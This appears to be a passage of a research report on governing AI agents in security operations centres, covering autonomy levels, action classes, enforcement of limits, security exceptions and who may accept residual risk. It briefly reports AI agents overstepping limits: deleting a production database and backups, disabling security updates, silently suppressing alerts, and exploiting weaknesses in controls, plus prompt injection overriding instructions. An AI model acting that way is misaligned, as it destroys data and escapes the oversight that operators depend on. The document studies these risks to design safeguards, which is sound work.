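The formula gives worse answers for dangerous tasks. If shutting down the payments service account scores 0.6 for complexity and 1 for risk, autonomy is 0.68, which falls in a gap between levels 2 and 3. If trust then rises to 0.9, autonomy becomes 0.92, or level 4, although a wrong shutdown would still stop every payment. Whenever the two weights add up to 1 or less, autonomy is at least as high as trust. Yet the same paper recommends that people oversee critical decisions such as taking down a service. It also gives no method for measuring the scores or choosing the weights, so the formula is better as a reminder of which factors to consider than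 as a way to set a level.

In their examples, blocking a known malicious address gets an autonomy of 0.8 to 1, sorting phishing emails 0.4 to 0.7, and investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw 0.1 to 0.3. At level 1, the AI only recommends locking an account. At level 3, it may run whole response playbooks by itself, but only in low-risk incidents.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

One agent can do both harmless and dangerous things, so Zeltser sets a level for each class of action instead of one for the whole agent. He uses five classes:

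- Read covers searches, such as looking up sign-in records. A wrong search changes nothing but may expose private data.
- Write covers changes that the AI can reverse by itself in the same system. Zeltser puts disabling an account here.
- Send covers messages to anyone outside the team that runs the agent, because nobody can unsend them.
- Spend covers money, paid computing and similar resources.
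- Delete covers anything that comes back only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it.

A Delete still counts as a Delete, not a Write, when the data has a backup, because the backup may be deleted too. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an AI agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database along with its backups.

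Isolating a computer from the network is classed as a Write, but stopping a program is classed as a Delete because the contents of its memory can't be restored. On a strict reading, ending the thief's sessions is also a Delete, since the AI can't restore the old tokens. When one command combines several classes, the lowest level among them applies. If a company lets the AI disable accounts without approval but requires approval for every Delete, a command that combined the two would need an analyst's approval.

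Each row of the matrix covers one workflow. Besides the autonomy levels, it names an accountable person, a gate (the point where someone approves, stops or reverses an action), the residual risk, and the events that reopen the decision. A complete row for the finance account might look like this, with invented values:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Suspected takeover of an ordinary finance employee's mail account, starting with an alert |
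| Read | Independent: sign-in records, the device register and mail rules, but not the text of messages |
| Write | Conditional: disable the account and turn off its new forwarding rule if the logs confirm both an unknown device and new external forwarding; at most five accounts an hour |
| Delete | Conditional: end that account's sessions; a person makes all other deletions |
| Send | Advisory: draft messages to the employee and the system owner |
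| Spend | Manual: only a person may release supplier payments |
| Accountable person | The SOC manager, by name |
| Gate | The AI pages the on-call analyst at once, who can restore the account; the incident lead approves any lockout of a service account, an executive or a sixth account |
| Residual risk and safeguard | A thief may keep some access for up to 90 minutes, so the analyst checks the mail rules again; a wrong lockout may delay the 07:00 payments, so a colleague can release them |
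| Re-evaluation | Return to Supervised after a missed payment run or more than 15 wrong lockouts per real attack in a quarter; review after any change of model; expires in six months |

Zeltser advises keeping high-impact actions at Supervised or lower when the agent reads text written by outsiders, or tightening the agent's limits. This row uses tighter limits because a thief can do a lot of damage before a sleeping analyst can respond.

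The company also needs to consider how many wrong lockouts should reopen the decision. In one of Zeltser's examples, two false isolations in a quarter bring back the approval requirement. But under the cost threshold, the company could accept up to 25 wrong lockouts of ordinary employees for each attack contained early. A limit of two would therefore withdraw authority from a system that was still saving the company money.

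### When a disabled account is hard to restore

A lockout is a recoverable Write for the account, but its effects on people who depend on that account may not be reversible. Suppose an AI responder disables a hospital doctor's account during a night shift, just before the doctor checks a patient's allergies. An analyst can restore the account, but the patient's care will already have been delayed. Restoring access may also take longer than removing it, as it does for mail in Microsoft 365.

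Zeltser's scheme can handle this case because it requires approval for actions that no one can reverse before the damage spreads. Locking out the doctor would still be a Write, but it would need approval. However, an intruder in her account could alter patient records while the request is pending. A narrower action may be better, such as blocking sign-ins from outside the hospital while the computers on the ward keep working. The company has to give clinicians their own row for this, since a single row for "user accounts" would apply the same rule to the doctor and the finance employee.

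Thousands of lockouts at once can be hard to reverse. A script could re-enable 5,000 accounts quickly if the SOC knew that all of them were safe. If the SOC had to check each user's identity first, at five minutes each, the work would take about 417 hours. The AI may also have locked out the administrators needed to restore access, or the account it needs to reverse its own changes.

One of Zeltser's examples limits the AI to five computers per incident. A per-incident limit wouldn't stop the AI from locking 5,000 accounts if a faulty signal opened a separate incident for each one, so the finance row counts lockouts per hour across all incidents.

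### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026, covers how an agent gets authority and how it could gain too much.

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys and an entry in a trusted registry. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that when people lend an agent their own login, nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. A separate identity also lets a SOC cut off a faulty agent without locking out an analyst.

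The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central check of every request, because checking permission only when an agent starts isn't enough. In one of their guidance's invented cases, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. The agent still relies on its start-up permissions, so the attacker can reach account functions that should have needed a new check. If every request were checked and the SOC manager withdrew the finance agent's authority at 01:30, that agent's attempt to disable an account at 02:00 would fail.

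An agent should not be able to change its own privileges. When it passes authority to another agent, the delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. Zeltser adds that delegation must never widen authority. For example, an agent that may only draft messages must not get them sent by passing them to an agent that may send them.

The guidance says that, by default, an agent should stop and call a person when it is uncertain. An agent that is confidently wrong won't stop, so the guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. For actions with moderate stakes, it suggests approval by several agents. Such approval is weak protection if the agents all rely on the same evidence, as AIDA's reviewers did when they accepted an incomplete search.

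The agencies recommend widening autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. They also recommend controls to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls this unplanned expansion "authority drift" and describes the damage broad access can do. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales agent, and used its access to take data from more than 700 organisations.

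Company policy should define who owns the risk of an agent and who is legally accountable for it. The guidance doesn't say which role that should be, and the company may not be free to choose the role itself.

The document only makes recommendations, although Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, describes part of it as a federal requirement. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which is hard to reconcile with an AI responder, yet they also explain how people should approve an agent's high-impact actions. Taken literally, the first recommendation would exclude the finance agent, since employees' sign-in records are sensitive. For a SOC that has already decided to use an agent, the detailed controls are more useful than this restriction.

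### From a written limit to an enforced one

A limit written in a table or in the model's instructions doesn't stop an agent that has broader permissions. PocketOS's chief executive said the company's agent could get past its guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that companies enforce security outside the model's reasoning, because prompt injection can override developers' instructions. AWS sells such controls, but the injection tests by Pandey and Bhujang support its point.

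For the finance row, enforcement could build on the separation of reading from acting:

1. The agent's own credential lets it search the permitted records and submit requests, but not disable accounts.
2. The agent asks to disable one named account and lists its evidence.
3. An ordinary program, the policy check, looks up the row. It confirms that the grant has not expired, that the account is not on the protected list and that the hourly cap leaves room. It also checks the mail system for the unknown device and the forwarding rule.
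4. If everything fits, the program issues a credential that works for a few minutes and only for that action on that account. Otherwise it sends the request to a person.
5. The sign-in system disables the account and records the change in a log that the agent can't edit.

The third step is why the row uses two recorded facts instead of a probability. The program can check whether a forwarding rule exists, but it would have to rely on the model's own estimate to apply a limit of "at least 4% likely to be an attack". The SOC should first confirm from past alerts that this combination of facts comes from a real attack more than 4% of the time.

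The policy check limits what the agent can do but can't verify that a permitted action is right. If the employee really has bought a new phone and set up forwarding, the request still passes every test and locks her out. An attacker who can produce the same two signs can also get accounts locked, but at most five an hour.

Logs need similar separation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on the log of the system that receives an action and treating the agent's own account as a claim to be checked. The SOC can then compare the two and investigate any difference, but someone still has to make the comparison. The article cites a case in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the tip went undetected for 72 days.

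An agent may also look for ways around these controls. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for organisations that train and test advanced agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise organisations to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to have a fast way to stop an agent. The practices can also apply to companies that only use agents, and a SOC has good reason to follow them because its agents work close to passwords and keys.

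Full enforcement is difficult because, as Zeltser notes, few current products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. Outlook does have separate permissions for sending mail and for reading or changing it. Where neither software nor a manual check can enforce a level, he recommends lowering it to one they can enforce. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST wants to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and its practical guide is still to come.

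### What should widen or withdraw authority

Zeltser would widen an agent's authority after a good record, such as a quarter of accurate isolations under supervision, but that may be too little evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of an agent's lockouts are wrong, a SOC needs about 300 correct lockouts in a row. At 20 lockouts a quarter, this would take almost four years, and the SOC would have to revisit the decision long before then, when the model is replaced. A SOC can collect cases faster by using staged attacks and harmless look-alikes. It can also accept a higher error rate where mistakes do little harm, as in the finance row.

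A record of approvals is also weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it appears. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approve well over 90% of its permission requests, so an agent could go a whole quarter without a rejection because nobody checked its work. NIST also warns that people may click "allow" out of habit. A better measure is what the SOC learns afterwards, such as whether the employee confirms that the sign-in was hers.

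Organizations should withdraw an agent's authority faster than they extend it. A serious wrong action, a change of model or a new connection to another system is enough reason to require approval again while someone investigates. The decision takes effect only when an engineer changes the agent's permissions, so Zeltser suggests measuring the delay between the decision and the change, and regularly comparing the table with the actual settings.

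He also makes every grant expire. Any grant above Supervised drops to Supervised if nobody renews it, and this includes searches. This prevents forgotten permissions from lasting for years, but if the finance row lapsed unnoticed, the agent would have to wait for approval at 02:00 before it could even read the sign-in records. The SOC should therefore get a warning several weeks before the expiry date.

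The main test of such a scheme is a simulation by Mohsin and colleagues, in which an AI assistant called CyberAlly helped ten defenders protect a port from four attackers. They report that investigations fell from three hours to one, response times from eight hours to 90 minutes, and the share of false positives from 70% to 35%. The assistant gained autonomy as the analysts came to trust it. But the paper doesn't compare autonomy levels or count wrong containment actions, although analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks. The results therefore suggest that the assistant saved time, but they don't show whether the autonomy levels prevented harm.

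The other two schemes have even less evidence behind them. Zeltser gives examples with invented values and reports no trial. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report no measured effects for their controls and warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

A large security provider could run an experiment on ordinary employees' accounts, choosing at random whether the AI acts alone or waits for approval on alerts that meet the row's conditions. It could then compare the damage from real attacks with the harm from wrong lockouts.

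## What is a security exception, and what changes when AI is involved?

A sound security exception names the rule it departs from, a reason, a substitute safeguard, an owner, an approver and an end date. AI can help prepare exceptions, and an AI agent may need one itself. The hardest case to govern is an AI system that keeps dismissing one kind of alert, because this in effect creates an exception that nobody requested or approved.

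### What the record should contain

In the finance case, the company's register of exceptions might include this entry, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule departed from | A second proof of identity at every sign-in, for 40 finance accounts |
| Reason | The old accounting program can't handle the second step |
| Compensating control | An alert on every sign-in from an unknown device, which an analyst reviews within 15 minutes at any hour |
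| Residual risk | A thief with a stolen password can read and forward mail until someone responds |
| Owner | The finance director, by name |
| Approver | The chief information security officer, in writing |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, when the new accounting program is due, or as soon as the alert stops working |

The alert should show that it replaces the second proof of identity, because the tier-1 analyst had no way of knowing this at 02:00. The system should also enforce the expiry date. If the 40 accounts are exempt because they belong to a sign-in group, the company can set their membership to end on 30 June, with a warning a month earlier in case the new program is late.

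New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500, requires multifactor authentication for anyone who uses a company's information systems, with a narrower requirement for some exempt companies. Section 500.12, in the New York Department of Financial Services' *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, lets the chief information security officer (CISO) "approve in writing the use of reasonably equivalent or more secure compensating controls", which the company must review at least once a year. A company without a CISO can't use compensating controls instead, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), a law firm's summary. Written approval may not be enough, since Data Protection Report's *NY DFS’s new MFA guidance* (2026) notes that examiners often focus on reasonableness.

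The finance department's alert would probably fail the New York test, because it only reports a thief once he is in, while a second proof of identity keeps him out. Restricting the accounts to company laptops would come closer to passing, since the stolen password would not work on the thief's own machine.

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, requires more detail about the substitute, which it calls a compensating control. An organisation may use one only if it has a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint, according to WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet*, a copy of the standard's form. The organisation must complete a separate worksheet for each requirement, recording the constraint, the aim of the original rule, and how the substitute meets that aim and deals with any added risk. WithPCI adds that an assessor must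 check whether every compensating control is sufficient. An assessor who helped to design a control may not assess it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*.

### AI that drafts or assesses a request

An AI system could do much of this paperwork. For the finance exception, it could list the accounts that use the old program, find the rule they depart from and fill in the form. It could also look for missing documents, since even important records can be incomplete. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's tax watchdog reviewed five high-impact AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service and found that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no record of data quality tests. An ordinary program can spot a missing document,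 so a language model would be more useful for noticing when a document contradicts the facts, for instance because someone has switched off the compensating control it describes.

An AI could draft a convincing case for a bad exception and mislead an approver who reads nothing else, much as the AI's explanations misled analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial. The person requesting the exception also supplies much of the text that the AI reads, and might slant it or plant instructions in it.

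The PCI rule on independence is a good model, so the system that drafts an exception request should not also assess it. An independent assessor should test the request's claims, for example by staging a sign-in from an unknown device and timing how long an analyst takes to open the alert.

Triage benchmarks don't measure how well AI handles security exception requests. A company could test this by giving its system 50 past requests, 20 of them with planted faults, and counting how many faults the system finds and how many sound requests it rejects. The company should also check whether approvers who read the AI's drafts still notice the faults, since the approvers make the final decision.

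### Exceptions that nobody requested

Suppose the 40 finance employees get new phones, and the unknown-device rule raises 40 harmless alerts in a week. An engineer might accept the AI's suggestion to suppress the rule for finance accounts, which stops the alerts. Or the AI might close each alert itself and continue after the last phone has arrived. In both cases, no analyst hears about the thief's sign-in at 02:00. The department now has neither the second proof of identity nor the alert that replaced it, but the register still lists the alert as a working compensating control.

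A person still has to decide on a request that AI drafts, and someone has to grant an agent any extra access it gets. But nobody submits a request to ignore a kind of alert, so that exception has no approver and no expiry date.

Checking individual verdicts may not reveal the problem either. A reviewer who reads any of the 40 closed alerts will probably agree with the AI, because each dismissal was correct. The mistake appears only when the AI treats the next unknown device in the same way. An engineer can read a suppression setting, but a language model's tendency to dismiss certain alerts may come from its training, its instructions or its notes on earlier cases, and it can change when the vendor updates the model.

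An AI agent can also depart from a rule through its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent with the goal of maximising uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarting a system. The agent would then have made an exception to the company's rule on updates without changing the rule itself.

A long run of harmless alerts is a weak reason to suppress later ones. On the earlier illustrative figures, an alert is worth a $20 review if the chance of an attack is at least 0.01%. If analysts have checked 200 alerts of one kind and found no attacks, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1.5%. To bring that limit down to 0.01%, they would have to check about 30,000 alerts and find no attacks. A known harmless cause is a much better reason to suppress alerts. If the SOC suppresses them only for the 40 phones the company has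 just issued, it removes the same false alarms and still gets an alert about the thief's device.

A SOC can look for these hidden exceptions in its own records:

1. Export all suppression settings and changes to detection rules, and check whether the register includes them.
2. Run the original detection rules over the stored logs. If a rule matched 400 events in a quarter but no person saw an alert from it, someone should find out why.
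3. Group the AI's dismissals by rule, department and stated reason, and pick out the groups in which it dismissed everything.
4. Plant a staged attack in each of those groups and see whether the AI escalates it.

The search should start with alerts that the register lists as compensating controls, because suppressing one leaves the account with no substitute for the missing safeguard. To keep a suppression, the SOC should record it as an ordinary exception with an owner, an approver and a short expiry period, perhaps 90 days. Otherwise it should remove the suppression or change how the AI handles those alerts.

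Ordinary software could catch new cases by opening a request whenever the AI has dismissed 50 alerts of one kind in a row. A lower threshold would create more paperwork, while a higher one would give an unnoticed attack more time. The AI should also not have permission to suppress detection rules on its own.

### How small exceptions add up

Approvers usually consider one exception at a time, and each may look acceptable. Suppose a company has 200 exceptions, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a breach in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 10%, the company could have no more than 21 such exceptions.

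Real exceptions often share a cause of failure, such as the same old program or the same alert. In the table, each exception's chance of failure stays at 0.5%, and only the number that fail together changes.

| How the 200 exceptions fail | Chance of any breach in a year | Breaches in a year that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
| In 10 separate groups of 20 | 4.9% | Usually 20 |
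| All together | 0.5% | 200 |

The long-run average in every row is one breach a year. Shared causes make a year without breaches more likely but a bad year much worse. A team that can handle one breach a year for 20 years may be unable to handle 20 on the same night.

A shared cause can also raise each exception's chance of causing a breach, because the 0.5% figure assumes that the compensating controls work. Suppose 50 of the 200 exceptions rely on the unknown-device alert, and each would have a 5% chance of causing a breach without it. If the AI stops escalating that alert and the exceptions otherwise fail independently, the chance of at least one breach rises from 63% to 96%, although nothing in the register has changed. The register should therefore show which exceptions depend on each control.

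These sums also leave out intruders who combine exceptions, for instance by entering through the finance account and then attacking a server that has an exception for overdue updates. Two exceptions that each seem minor may be serious together, and an approver can see this only by looking at the whole register.

### When an AI agent needs wider access

An AI agent may need more access than company policy allows. For example, the policy might limit each program to one department's records, while the SOC's agent has to search every department's. This case is easier to govern because someone has to grant the access. Zeltser compares such grants to the policy exceptions that security teams already issue with expiry dates.

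The record should describe everything the access makes possible, as well as its purpose. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and an attacker who gains control of that access can alter contracts and approve payments. A record that said only "manages purchasing" would have described the agent's purpose accurately without warning an approver of that risk.

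### How US agencies waive safeguards on AI

Sometimes the exception is to a safeguard on the AI system itself. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up a formal process for such exceptions in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum applies to federal agencies but not to private companies or national security systems.

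The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. They must also collect feedback from users and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal. An AI responder that can disconnect a federal dam's controls could well count as high-impact, but one that locks an ordinary employee's mail account probably would not.

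OMB allows only an agency's chief AI officer to waive a safeguard. The officer must coordinate with other relevant officials and may not delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system and its context, that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

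The officer must then keep a central list of waivers, certify each one every year and reassess it after significant changes. The agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it, and publish a summary with the justification as far as law and policy allow. An agency with no waivers or determinations must say so publicly, as the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general does in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting*.

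This process is probably stricter than many company registers, but OMB doesn't require a substitute safeguard, and the memorandum has no provision for a waiver to lapse if the officer fails to certify it. The chief AI officer, who approves the waivers, also has a conflict of interest because the job includes promoting AI adoption.

An agency may not need a waiver to let an AI system act before a person reviews the action. In a footnote, OMB accepts that human approval is impracticable when an AI-enabled safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm. The agency must still decide how to oversee the system. OMB doesn't specify whether a system that disables accounts counts as a safety mechanism of this kind.

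Agencies were still working under the memorandum in October 2026, when the Treasury's watchdog applied it to the Internal Revenue Service. They had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI functions concerned. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around that date for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that most did not mention waivers. The Department of Energy had issued one of the few waivers in use, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

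Agencies more often avoid the safeguards by deciding that they don't apply. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory. Another 110 belong to categories that OMB presumes are high-impact, but agencies decided that these systems were not. Some reclassifications are easy to defend, such as the Department of Energy's decision on Microsoft's Copilot office assistant.

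Others depend on how carefully people review the AI's work. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel agency considers most uses of AI in hiring not to be high-impact, partly because an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the AI's logic before adopting its work. The experiments on human approval suggest that officials will often do less than that.

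Some changes at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the border agency downgraded a traveller identity system without giving a reason, and deleted what it had reported about the safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and meet other conditions.

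Reclassification can therefore remove a safeguard without a waiver, much as dismissing an alert removes a control without an exception. OMB requires agencies to document and publish decisions that a presumed high-impact system is not high-impact. But unlike waivers, these decisions don't need yearly certification, so a wrong one can last indefinitely.

DHS has since given itself a broader power to make exceptions. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses of AI. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

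MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the chief AI officer must document the reasons for a waiver and comply with the law and governmentwide policy. OMB's rules on reporting and yearly certification should therefore still apply when DHS waives an OMB safeguard. But if DHS waives a ban that exists only in its own directive, the public may never find out.

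## Who may accept residual risk under current rules?

In a US federal agency, only a designated senior official may accept the residual risk of running a system, and that official can't delegate the decision. The main international standards assign the decision to risk owners or other designated managers. EU law makes a company's management body responsible for cybersecurity risk but lets other people accept particular risks. None of these rules specifies who should accept the risk of letting an AI tool disable accounts by itself.

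### The authorizing official

The most explicit rules are in SP 800-37 Revision 2, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). US government policy requires federal agencies to use this framework, and other organisations can adopt it. Each system has an authorizing official, a senior official or executive who formally takes responsibility for its operation. A related rule in NIST's catalogue of safeguards, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires this official to authorise the system before it starts operating.

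Authorizing officials usually control the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. For a payments system, the official might be the agency's chief financial officer. Federal agencies may give the role only to government personnel, not contractors. The system owner cannot be the authorizing official, because they would be approving their own work. Several officials can share the role if they document how they will share it.

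The decision has four main steps:

1. The system owner assembles an authorization package. It contains the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports on how well the safeguards work, a plan for fixing weaknesses and an executive summary.
2. The authorizing official, or a designated representative, works out how large the risk is, together with the agency's security chief. If the system handles personal data, the privacy chief reviews the package first.
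3. The official or the representative chooses a response to each risk, such as fixing a weakness or proposing to accept it.
4. The official consults whoever oversees risk across the agency, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs.

The authorizing official's representative can do almost everything except accept the risk and sign the decision, which NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) reserves for the official.

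The signed decision sets conditions, an expiry date or a review schedule, and any events that would reopen it. If the agency monitors the system well enough, the official can drop the expiry date and keep accepting the risk on the basis of regular reports. If the official refuses to accept the risk, the agency must not run the system and must stop it if it is already running.

NIST expects the authorizing official to review the authorization package before signing but doesn't say how closely. It also encourages agencies to generate packages automatically and to present summaries to officials. This saves time, but an official who reads only the summary could miss a serious flaw. For an AI responder, the summary should at least give its miss rate, the number of wrong lockouts and the worst loss it could cause if it malfunctioned for one night.

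Earlier in the process, the crosswalk also lets a system owner determine which of the assessors' findings "present no harm to the organization". That is close to accepting a risk, which the system owner has no authority to do. But the original findings stay in the assessors' report, so a careful authorizing official can still disagree.

### How the other rules compare

The table covers the parts of each text that deal with deciding on risk. In DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, "ICT" means information and communication technology.

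| Rule | Who decides | What must be documented | What may be delegated | Is AI mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-37 Revision 2 | The authorizing official | The authorization package and the signed decision | Everything except accepting the risk and signing | No specific rules |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Risk owners, who approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk | The risk assessment, the treatment plan and the reasons for including or leaving out safeguards | Not specified; top management assigns roles | No |
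| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Risk tolerance, roles, and residual risks to buyers and end users | Not specified | Yes, throughout |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | "Designated management" | The AI risk treatment plan and an assessment of the system's impact | The organisation chooses which managers to designate | Yes, throughout |
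| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 26 | The provider judges residual risk; the deployer assigns people to oversee the system | The provider's risk management; the logs that the deployer controls | Oversight, to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| NIS2, Article 20 | The management body approves security measures and oversees them | Not specified in this article | Not specified in this article | No; the introductory recitals encourage its use in security |
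| DORA, Article 5 | The management body sets the risk tolerance and approves the ICT risk framework | The framework, the strategy and the division of roles | Day-to-day work, but not ultimate responsibility | No |

ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, is more flexible than NIST because it doesn't require a risk owner to be a senior executive. In the finance case, the finance director would qualify, and so might the manager who runs the accounting program. This suits small companies, but in a large one, junior managers could end up accepting risks that affect the whole company.

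ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar process to AI systems. A company certified to both standards may therefore need two approvals for an AI responder, one from the risk owner and one from the designated management, though the same person can give both. The NIST AI framework is voluntary and less precise. It makes executives responsible for AI risk decisions but doesn't require anyone to sign a particular document.

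NIS2 requires management bodies to approve cybersecurity risk-management measures, which isn't quite the same as accepting the risk that remains. Their members must take training, and national law must allow authorities to hold them liable for breaches of the rules. EU Regulation 2024/2690 is more explicit for some digital businesses, including cloud companies and managed security providers. It requires residual risks to be accepted by either the management body or people with the authority to manage those risks, and the management body must receive adequate reports.

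Regulation 2024/1774, a more detailed supplement to DORA, requires a financial firm to assign responsibility for accepting any residual ICT risk that exceeds its tolerance. The firm must also keep an inventory of the risks it has accepted, with the reasons, and review them at least once a year. A board can therefore delegate individual decisions to accept risk, but it remains responsible for the arrangement as a whole.

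### When the AI Act's duties begin

As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to comply with Articles 9, 14 and 26 of the AI Act. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies must already take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended Act doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

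Even after those dates, the three articles will apply to an AI responder only if it counts as high-risk. It could count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidelines distinguish safety components from cybersecurity components. One of the Act's recitals also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from that category.

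The European Union's amendment makes this less certain because it counts AI systems as safety components if their failure "would endanger health and safety". A responder that wrongly locked out the operators of a power network might meet that test, although its purpose is cybersecurity. I expect most responders in ordinary offices to stay outside the high-risk category, but an electricity company should get legal advice before assuming that its own does.

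The Act also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, with some exceptions. A tool that looks for intruders in staff accounts probably falls outside this category, but one that scores employees as possible insider threats might fall within it. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* notes that describing a system as "human-in-the-loop" won't automatically exempt it.

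If an AI responder were classed as high-risk, Article 9 of the EU AI Act would require its provider to reduce residual risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgement. Article 14 would require a design that lets people understand the system, override its decisions and stop it. Article 26 would require the company using it to assign that oversight to competent people with enough authority. The analyst on duty could therefore be responsible for stopping the responder without having accepted the risk of running it.

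### Should the security chief accept the risk?

Security specialists disagree about whether the CISO should accept risk or only advise the business owner who gains from taking it. NIST favours the second arrangement. In its crosswalk, an agency's security chief recommends responses, gives an opinion on whether the risk is acceptable, and can serve as the authorizing official's representative. The security chief can't sign off on the risk in those roles, but a business owner may serve as the authorizing official.

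The main argument for having the business owner accept the risk is that the same person should weigh the benefit and the cost. The finance director knows what it would cost to replace the old accounting program and when the payments are due. If she has to sign for the risk of keeping the program, she also has a reason to pay for its replacement. A CISO who signs instead takes the blame for a decision about somebody else's budget, and also judges whether the security team's own safeguards are good enough.

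People who want the CISO to decide reply that business owners often neither understand the risk nor bear all of it. Suppose an exception saves the finance department $30,000 a year but adds $10,000 to its expected annual losses and $40,000 to those of other departments, because an intruder could move on to their systems. The finance department would gain $20,000 a year if its director accepted the risk, but the company would lose $20,000. The CISO is also more likely to notice that 50 separate exceptions all depend on the same alert.

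New York's rule for financial companies lets the CISO approve equivalent substitutes for multifactor authentication. Judging equivalence is a narrower, more technical power than accepting extra risk in return for a business benefit, so the rule supports the CISO's side less than it might seem to.

I think the business owner should normally sign, as long as an executive senior to both decides when the CISO objects. That executive has to consider the other departments' $40,000 as well as the finance department's savings. Giving the CISO the final decision would also deal with the shared losses, but a CISO who is likely to be blamed for any breach may refuse risks worth taking.

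The CISO should propose an AI responder, and someone responsible for the work it affects should accept the risk. The finance director signs for her accounting program because her department benefits from it. By that reasoning the CISO would sign for the responder, since the security team benefits, but its mistakes mostly harm other departments, so NIST's ban on authorizing one's own system works better here.

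### What personal liability has meant in practice

Two US cases made security chiefs worry that they could be personally punished for breaches. One ended without any finding against the security chief, and the other ended in a criminal conviction. Both were about what the security chief or the company had told outsiders, not about a properly recorded decision to accept a risk.

In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown. Attackers had used SolarWinds' software to reach its customers in a campaign discovered in 2020. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the SEC alleged that SolarWinds had told investors only about generic, hypothetical risks while the company and Brown knew of specific problems. CPO Magazine's *SEC Civil Actions Against SolarWinds and Its CISO Dismissed With Prejudice* reports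 that the SEC sought financial penalties and a ban on Brown serving as an officer or director of a public company.

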